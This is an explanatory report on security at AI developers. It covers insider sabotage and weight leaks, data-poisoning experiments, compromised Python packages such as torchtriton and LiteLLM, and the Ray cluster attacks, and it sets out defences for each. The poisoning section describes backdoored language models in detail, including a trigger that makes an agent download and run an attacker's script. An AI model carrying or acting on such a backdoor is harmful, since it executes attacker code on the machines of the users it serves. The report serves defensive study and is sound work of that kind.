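In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had seriously damaged ByteDance's large language model. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that the company confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a project. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that ByteDance rejected claims that the damage involved millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. The company said the interference affected a research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business.

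ByteDance's lawsuit contains more detail, but only one side's claims. The company accuses the former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), which cites a Chinese newspaper. ByteDance declined to comment on the suit when the news broke (Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024)).

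A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case, but no judgment appears to be public. ByteDance is asking for 8 million yuan, which may differ from what the interference cost.

In December 2024, a paper with Tian as its first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His department at ByteDance had published it with Peking University, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. If the accusations are true, an employer can learn little about the risk of sabotage from the quality of an intern's research.

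### When sabotage looks like a bug

After Ding's theft, Google's designs still worked, but the company could no longer be sure who had them. A saboteur may make a company's work unreliable without stealing its secrets.

A company can repair sabotage more completely than theft if it knows what was changed and when. It can restore clean code and repeat the experiments, but it can't make a stolen design secret again. Until it knows what was changed, it has to distrust every checkpoint and result from the period. Researchers may also have dropped a good idea because sabotaged experiments made it look bad, and they can't identify that idea by restoring a backup.

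Training runs often fail because chips break, programs run out of memory, or researchers choose settings that don't work. A saboteur can disguise an attack as one of these failures by occasionally stopping a job, changing the order of the data, or slightly altering a setting.

Suppose a team normally loses three runs a week to crashes, and a saboteur causes one more each week. Even without sabotage, the team would see four or more crashes in about 35 per cent of weeks. After two months it would have counted about 32 crashes instead of 24, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 7 per cent of the time. This example assumes that ordinary crashes occur independently at a steady rate. A team that only counts failures may therefore take months to suspect sabotage.

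Reproducible runs provide a more direct test. The team records the exact code, settings, software versions, data order and random seed of each run. When a result looks odd, someone restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint on a separate machine, using code that a colleague has reviewed, and compares the two. Small rounding differences are normal, but a large and repeatable difference needs an explanation. The team also has to check any shared packages before loading them on the second machine, because a package altered by a saboteur would spoil both runs in the same way and the comparison would not reveal it.

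### Leaks by people with permission

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone leaked a copy on the online forum 4chan, and it spread freely from there. Nobody had to break into Meta; the source was presumably one of the approved recipients or someone close to them.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a Mistral model to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older model.

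Neither leaker had to defeat the developer's network controls, because the developer had already sent the weights outside. Meta could revoke a researcher's permission but could not recall the copies already in circulation. A developer that wants to keep control of its weights has to keep them on its own machines and let outsiders use the model there. If it sends out weights, watermarking each copy differently may at least discourage recipients from sharing them.

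The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 also misused legitimate access, but Anthropic could cut them off because they never held the weights.

### Which controls would have acted

The table compares the steps in these cases with controls that could have blocked or revealed them. The ByteDance rows follow the company's allegations.

| Step | Control that would have acted | Main weakness |
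|---|---|---|
| Ding opens designs for chips outside his own work | Least access, set project by project | He needed some confidential files to do his job |
| Ding pastes text into notes and makes PDFs | Data-loss monitoring that recognises copied text | Misses photographs and rewritten text |
| Ding uploads PDFs to a personal account | Block on personal accounts, with two-person approval for exceptions | Does not cover other ways out |
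| Ding repeats this for 11 months | A running total of transfers for each employee | Unusual but legitimate work raises alarms |
| Ding says he has deleted everything | Search of past logs after any confirmed breach | Works only if the company keeps old logs |
| The intern alters training code | Review by a second person before the code runs | Reviewers can miss a subtle change |
| The altered code disrupts training | Reproducible runs on separately built machines | Costs computing time |
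| ByteDance tries to establish who did it | Logs that the insider cannot edit | Identify an account, which someone else may have used |
| A recipient of LLaMA or the Mistral model shares the weights | Access through the developer's machines | Outsiders cannot freely modify the model |

A developer can recognise copied text without relying on labels. Software divides each confidential document into short overlapping runs of words and stores a hash of each. It then does the same with every outgoing file and looks for matches. Most of the runs stay the same even if someone moves the text into another application or changes the file format. But the software has to read the file on the laptop before anyone encrypts it, and it is of little use against someone who photographs the screen.

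Ding uploaded about 25 documents a week on average. An alarm set to detect hundreds of files in a day could have missed this, but a monthly total would have shown more than a hundred confidential documents going to one private account. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been simpler and would have applied from the first day.

Two-person approval would have been less useful when Ding read the files, because no company can ask a colleague to approve every document an engineer opens. The rule is more practical when material leaves the network or when someone wants to change code that other teams run.

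Logs need their own protection because an insider may be able to delete them. One method is to send each entry immediately to a system that different people administer, and to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who later removes or changes an entry breaks the chain of hashes. When Google questioned Ding, it would have needed logs going back more than 18 months to find his first upload.

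An insider-threat programme combines warnings from different departments. Security knew about the uploads in December, the building system had the badge scans, and Ding's manager received his resignation. The resignation alone could have prompted a routine search of his transfers, even if nobody had heard about the conference in Beijing. Such programmes are especially valuable where people have permanent access to weights, since Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 standard stops them.

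### Privacy, trust and research speed

Monitoring of this kind exposes innocent employees to suspicion. Suppose one of a company's 10,000 employees is a thief. An alarm that catches the thief nine times in ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred will produce about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be correct. An employer that treated each alert as an accusation would do a lot of harm and soon lose its staff's cooperation.

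A better first response is a narrow search of the person's past transfers. If this second check also wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it leaves about one innocent person alongside the thief. In practice the errors will overlap, because people who handle many documents are likely to trigger both checks. Someone still has to talk to the employee and consider ordinary explanations, but they would already have the logs, which Google's investigator apparently did not have on 8 December.

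Employers can also limit what the monitoring reveals. Software can compare file hashes without showing anyone the contents. The company can require approval from both a security officer and a lawyer before anyone reads private material, delete logs after a fixed period and tell employees what it records. A short retention period protects privacy but also helps a patient thief. Ding's case is a reason to keep transfer records for at least two years, even if the company deletes data that is more personal sooner.

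Some researchers will feel that such rules show a lack of trust, and a laboratory where people hesitate to share ideas will do worse research. But the badge scans suggest that clear rules can also protect employees from one another. According to prosecutors, the colleague who scanned Ding's badge was his former intern. A junior employee can refuse a favour more easily when everyone knows that the company forbids it and checks.

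The objection about speed is strongest for code review. A researcher may try dozens of small changes in a day, and waiting for a colleague to approve each one would take too long. The developer can let people experiment freely on their own jobs, within a limit on computing time, and require review only for changes to shared code, other teams' runs and important checkpoints. An insider could still ruin their own experiments, but would need a second person's approval to change anyone else's.

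## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Anyone outside an AI company can try to sabotage its models by publishing a page on the public web and hoping the company collects it as training text.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. If an unusual phrase keeps appearing before the same kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing documents in which a chosen trigger phrase comes just before examples of the unwanted behaviour. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

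Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be much harder to poison than small ones.

### What the researchers did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice the standard amount.

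The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure as soon as pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, ends. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can often be measured reliably only after further training.

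To measure success, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of all four sizes. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

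### Why the number matters more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to fill 0.1 per cent of each model's training text.

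| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, collecting more data doesn't make developers safer, and it adds more places where an attacker can publish.

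Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. But the amount of clean text also made little difference among models of the same size. Models with 600 million parameters learned the backdoor from about the same number of poisoned documents whether they were trained on half or twice the standard amount of text, and the same was true of models with 2 billion parameters.

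Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the attack.

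These results weaken the case for one piece of official advice. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones. The guide says this works only if the poisoned examples are few, but 250 is few, and twenty times as much clean text did not help.

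Clean text seems more useful against a backdoor when the model trains on it after the poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoors slowly weakened, though at different speeds.

### What later experiments found

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a 13-billion-parameter model is far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

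Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time and so use the same backdoor for different attacks.

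The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, or about half a million short documents, and then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. They tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command.

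| Parameters | File path, single attempt | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare characters, single attempt | Rare characters, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The figures for 32 attempts matter because an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, and the largest was the most vulnerable.

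The paper also contains evidence that 250 documents are not always enough. In five additional runs with that number, the finished agents never issued the command. However, these documents were about 200 tokens long, so together they contained roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 in the 2025 experiment. With 2,500 documents, which contained a similar amount of poisoned text to the 2025 experiment, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

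It is still unclear whether a fixed number of documents is enough for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare characters as the trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each result comes from a single run, and chance could explain much of the difference, since three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at the full 0.1 per cent poisoning rate had success rates ranging from 3.8 to 20 per cent.

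For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but with a higher threshold. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed, so a developer should not count on that training to remove one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, the success rate of their file-path backdoor in the largest model fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. They had planted their backdoor earlier and taught the model a different behaviour, so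 it is hard to say which difference mattered.

### Datasets that change after indexing

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the dataset. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed that an attacker could cheaply get poisoned data into a training set. Some large image datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists of links, and developers download the images some time after the curator indexes them. If a website's domain registration expires in between, an attacker can buy the domain and put different content there. According to the NSA guide, an attacker could often buy control of enough content for an effective attack for about $1,000, and $60 could be enough for one dataset, COYO-700M.

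Cryptographic hashes fix this particular problem. The curator publishes a hash of each image alongside its link, and the developer discards any download whose hash does not match. This also discards images that someone has harmlessly resized, but a developer with billions of images can do without some of them.

An attacker can also poison the data before the curator computes any hashes. Wikipedia releases copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages shortly beforehand and leave volunteers too little time to undo the changes. The 2023 research estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, or nearly three times the share in the main agent experiment. The NSA guide recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing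 edits until someone has reviewed them.

Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because they change constantly and have no trusted original to compare with. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Graf and others that found poisoned content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. New Zealand's NCSC writes that attackers are already poisoning training data, but names no victim.

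### Six layers of protection

A developer can start with source selection, preferring publishers that control who writes for them and giving less weight to anonymous pages. For the open web, the NSA guide suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. The developer then loses useful information that only one site has published. Source selection also fails when an attacker can edit a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.

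Hashing and versioning protect data after the developer has collected it, but they can't detect a document that was already poisoned when it arrived. The NSA guide recommends a signed database in which staff can add entries but not overwrite them, and everyone signs their own changes. If the database fails a check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. With these records, a developer can trace which models were trained on a bad file.

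Filtering can catch some of those documents. The ones in the 2025 experiment would be fairly easy to find because they contained hundreds of random tokens. Hu and colleagues had much more success with ordinary prose than with documents that imitated conversations with an agent. One example of the prose was a note on a software update that mentioned the file path and the command together. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7 per cent for ordinary prose and 3.2 per cent for the imitated conversations.

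Even an imperfect filter makes the attacker do more work. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter catches 90 per cent, the attacker has to publish about 2,500. At 99 per cent, it's 25,000. These figures assume that the filter is equally likely to catch each document, but an attacker who finds a style of writing that the filter misses can use that style for every document.

Access control on datasets stops people from adding documents after the filter has run. The developer can limit who may change the data and require a second person to approve each change, much as it can for training code like the code the ByteDance intern allegedly altered. These controls do not stop a contractor whose job is to write training examples from writing poisoned ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that poisoning 2 per cent of 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse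 harmful requests was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. One contractor could write those 90 examples. A developer should therefore limit the number of unreviewed examples it accepts from any one person, rather than the share of the dataset that person may supply.

Testing for triggers is the first layer that examines the model itself. It works best against careless attackers. *SilentCall* found that a backdoor stops being hidden if the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones, so testers can catch it without knowing the trigger. A well-made backdoor is much harder to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, and trying a million every second would take about four years. The trigger may not even be a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, and 90 poisoned examples gave an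 average success rate of 91 per cent.

A developer who can't find the trigger can still restrict what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few privileges and requiring approval for risky commands. Their backdoor would also fail on a machine that can connect only to approved addresses, because the agent could not download the script.

The last layer is the ability to retrain from a clean checkpoint. This requires a record of when the model was trained on each document, and old checkpoints that nobody has altered. Signatures can help confirm that the checkpoints are unaltered. Even then, the developer may have to repeat most of the training. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4 per cent of the run.

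A checkpoint from 40 per cent of the way through training would have been trained on about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to plant the backdoor in the 2025 experiment. The developer could remove the rest and resume training from that checkpoint, but would be relying on a threshold measured for one simple behaviour. Poisoned fine-tuning data is much easier to undo, because the developer can go back to the model from before fine-tuning.

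## Compromised software packages: PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM

A developer can quarantine and inspect a dataset before training on it. Outside software has to run to be useful, and once running, it can usually do whatever the program that loaded it can do.

Programmers usually install packages that other people have published, rather than write their own code, for tasks such as reading images or connecting to a cloud service. In AI, most of these packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, called dependencies, so a list of a few dozen can grow to hundreds. A company that trains and serves models may depend on thousands.

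These packages run in programs that have access to valuable secrets. A training job needs keys to the storage that holds data and checkpoints, and a public service needs keys to its databases. Programs often keep such keys in environment variables, settings that every package in the program can read, so even a package that only draws progress bars can read the same keys as the training code.

### The counterfeit torchtriton package, December 2022

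PyTorch, which many developers use to build and train models, comes in stable releases and nightly test builds. In 2022 the nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team hosted on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. The standard installer gave the PyPI version priority, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux got the counterfeit. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

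According to PyTorch, the counterfeit package collected environment variables, up to 1,000 small files from the user's home directory, and the keys used to log in to other machines. It sent this data out inside DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up internet addresses. The malicious code ran only when a program loaded the package. PyTorch did not load it by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen.

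People could download the counterfeit package from 25 to 30 December, but PyTorch's stable releases were not affected. PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of the 30th and published a warning the next day, without naming any victims or whoever had found it. It removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Affected users could not verify this and still had to replace their keys. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later used the case in its playbook on sharing information about AI incidents.

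### The Ultralytics build, December 2024

Ultralytics, which publishes the image-recognition model YOLO, built its package automatically on GitHub, where it keeps its code. To save time, the build reused cached files from earlier runs. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker targeted this cache, and the company's own build system then published the malicious code along with the real package.

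The code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. A developer warned other users in a GitHub discussion, and Ultralytics apparently paused its automatic releases, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The attacker then published a second round of malicious versions using an old PyPI access token that Ultralytics had never revoked.

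Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) reported in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours across both rounds. They thought the number of victims might be substantial but did not name any. Mining cryptocurrency was a fairly mild use of this access, since the attackers could have used the same route to deliver a program that stole keys or checkpoints.

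Investigators could tell the two rounds apart using PyPI's signed records of how versions reached it. The first round had normal records, so it must have come through the company's build system. The second had none, and nobody had changed the source code at the time, which pointed to a stolen token.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Organisations often run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to AI companies, so one machine may hold the API keys for several providers.

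The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. After an earlier break-in, Trivy's maker, Aqua, replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Aqua believes the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

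On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system always installed Trivy's latest version without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers obtained the project's publishing credentials this way.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. One contained a file that Python runs every time it starts (Schneier, 2026, *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*), so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

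Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, alerted others after the code severely disrupted his computer. Better-written code might have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the reports and quarantined the package itself. It received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, paused new releases and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate.

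### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists isolated tests, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM said that on 21 October the new system "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

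The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's final account:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave access to every repository.
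3. The attacker used that access to run build jobs that collected the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases normally needed approval from an account tied to one office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers. Two-person approval then gave little protection, because the attacker had used one stolen token to get the other two.

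The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and some container images remained available for about two and a half hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

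The attacker also deleted records of the release, which hampered the investigation. LiteLLM withdrew the malicious version and began replacing tokens across its systems. In November it stopped using a stored key to sign releases.

### Which AI companies were affected in 2026

LiteLLM confirmed both attacks on its own package. On 11 May, attackers also published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, which customers use to connect to Mistral's models. The same campaign affected more than 170 other packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the incident. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's service without that package. The attack threatened customers' keys and files more directly than Mistral's model weights.

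In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says only that the attack may have exposed these organisations' credentials. A company's domain could appear in the archive because a supplier held one of its keys, so the figure is not a count of successful break-ins.

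The developer blog techfordev names Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI, as the first publicly identified victim. The post is weak evidence because it dates the attack to mid-March, more than a week too early. If the post is right about Mercor, this may have been the breach that reportedly helped a group find Claude Mythos Preview in April.

By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the second LiteLLM attack.

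### From package names to stolen credentials

The attackers' methods of entry changed over these four years. The person who uploaded torchtriton only had to register an unclaimed name. The Ultralytics attacker tampered with an automated build, and the LiteLLM attackers relied on stolen credentials. The methods overlapped, since the second round of the Ultralytics attack already used a stolen token, and the October attacker used stolen tokens to take over a build system.

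According to PyPI, malicious code collects publishing tokens from developers who install it, and attackers use those tokens to alter more packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March campaign from Trivy through several other tools to LiteLLM, and three days later to Telnyx, another Python package.

### What a developer can do when installing packages

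The simplest protection is to pin packages with a lock file that records the exact version and hash of every package, including dependencies. The installer then rejects any download whose hash does not match. This would have blocked all the malicious versions described here, unless someone updated the lock file while one of them was available. In March, pinned dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official container image.

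Many users did not pin LiteLLM to a specific version. It normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 while the March versions were available. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46 per cent of that, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the latest version. Developers also need to pin the tools they use to build and check software. LiteLLM pinned the packages in its container image but not the scanner that examined its code.

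An internal mirror is a company server that holds copies of outside packages. All the company's other machines install from it, and it accepts new versions only after a waiting period. PyPI gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but not torchtriton, which was available for about five days. To block torchtriton, the mirror would also have needed a rule that packages with certain names may come only from PyTorch's server.

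A waiting period works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. McMahon discovered the March attack because he had installed the new version. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new uploads for PyPI, and they might miss code that looks harmless until it runs.

Blocking outbound traffic can prevent malicious code from sending stolen keys to the attacker, although the code can still run. The developer has to approve exact domains, because the attacker's domain in March contained LiteLLM's name. The developer also has to control DNS queries as well as web traffic, because torchtriton sent files out through DNS. This works well for a gateway that needs to contact only a few AI providers, but it is less practical on a laptop used to browse the web all day. An attacker might still send data through an approved service.

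A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package and version in a system. It helps staff find affected machines quickly, but it does not stop an attack. The security firm Check Point warns in Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* that many organisations may not know they use LiteLLM because it comes inside other AI products.

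The software inventory also needs to cover past versions. A machine could install a malicious version in the morning and replace it by the evening, after the keys had been stolen. A list of the keys each machine can access would help just as much, because staff have to replace those keys. Aqua and LiteLLM both suffered a second attack after failing to replace or revoke exposed keys properly.

### What a publisher can do

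Publishers can replace permanent access tokens with ones that expire quickly. Under PyPI's version, Trusted Publishing, GitHub confirms that a request comes from a particular project's release process, and PyPI then issues a short-lived token. This would probably have stopped the March attack because there would have been no permanent token to steal. Ultralytics already used Trusted Publishing, but its forgotten old token still worked. In October, LiteLLM's own release system did the publishing, so the attacker did not need a PyPI token.

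Build provenance is a record of the source code and build process that produced a file. The SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines three levels of assurance for it:

- **Build level 1:** The publisher provides provenance, but someone could forge it.
- **Build level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance.
- **Build level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it builds.

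Level 3 does not allow one build to plant files in another's cache, which was the weakness at Ultralytics. An installer that required valid provenance would also have rejected torchtriton, the second round of compromised Ultralytics releases and the March versions of LiteLLM.

After March, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance to prevent silent changes to published releases. In October the malicious code got in before publication, so the signatures were genuine. But the build records for the container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Software that compared this name with the expected one could have rejected the image, while a check of the signature alone would have accepted it.

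The table shows what each control would have done if the developer or publisher had already had it in place.

| Control | torchtriton | Ultralytics | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Mirror with a three-day wait | Limits exposure; stops it with a rule on package sources | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
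| Short-lived publishing credentials only | No effect | Stops the second round | Probably stops it | No effect |
| Build provenance, checked before installation | Stops it | Stops the second round; level 3 also stops the first | Stops it | Stops it only if the check covers the source |
| Component inventory | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Limits damage if it covers DNS | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

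### Updating too early or too late

A developer who avoids new versions also misses security fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. That kept out the malicious code, but LiteLLM later disclosed a serious flaw in how versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 checked API keys. Someone who followed the advice by staying on 1.82.6 and then forgot to update would have kept the flaw.

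Another flaw, disclosed in April, let anyone with a low-privilege key run commands on a LiteLLM gateway. In June, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Waiting three days to update in April would probably have added little risk, but waiting two months could have let an attacker take control of the gateway.

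AI may make even short delays in updating more dangerous. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to work out a vulnerability from its published fix before users have updated. The company therefore plans to send the most serious fixes privately to organisations before publishing them. This protects those organisations sooner but leaves other users unknowingly vulnerable for longer.

Developers can reduce the conflict by waiting before ordinary updates but installing security fixes immediately. Dependabot and Renovate, which automate updates, already skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. An independent security advisory should trigger the exception, since an attacker who controls a release can describe it as urgent. The developer can first run the new version on an isolated machine without real keys, which may take an hour instead of three days.

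## Attacks on Ray computing clusters and how they became shared intelligence

A fully updated package can still let attackers in if strangers can reach the machine it runs on. This happened with Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Attackers have been taking over exposed Ray installations since at least September 2023, and security researchers have published enough detail for other organisations to look for these attacks and block them.

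### What Ray does and what it assumes

Large models do not fit in the memory of a single machine, so developers run them on clusters. Ray takes an ordinary Python program and divides its work among the machines. Developers use Ray to train, adapt and run models. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users.

People can send jobs to a cluster through Ray's Jobs API, which uses the same network port as the web dashboard. A job can contain almost any command. Until late 2025, Ray did not check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run code on the cluster. Ray's documentation told operators to run Ray only in a "safe network environment" and to keep strangers out with firewalls or similar controls.

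Many operators did not do this. In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells monitoring software, found that popular deployment templates made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on. Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged the same setting. On a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, this setting put the dashboard on the open internet and removed Ray's only layer of protection.

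### The campaign reported in March 2024

Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through a vulnerability in AI infrastructure. The victims, which Oligo did not name, included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. The oldest malicious command Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the vulnerability became public.

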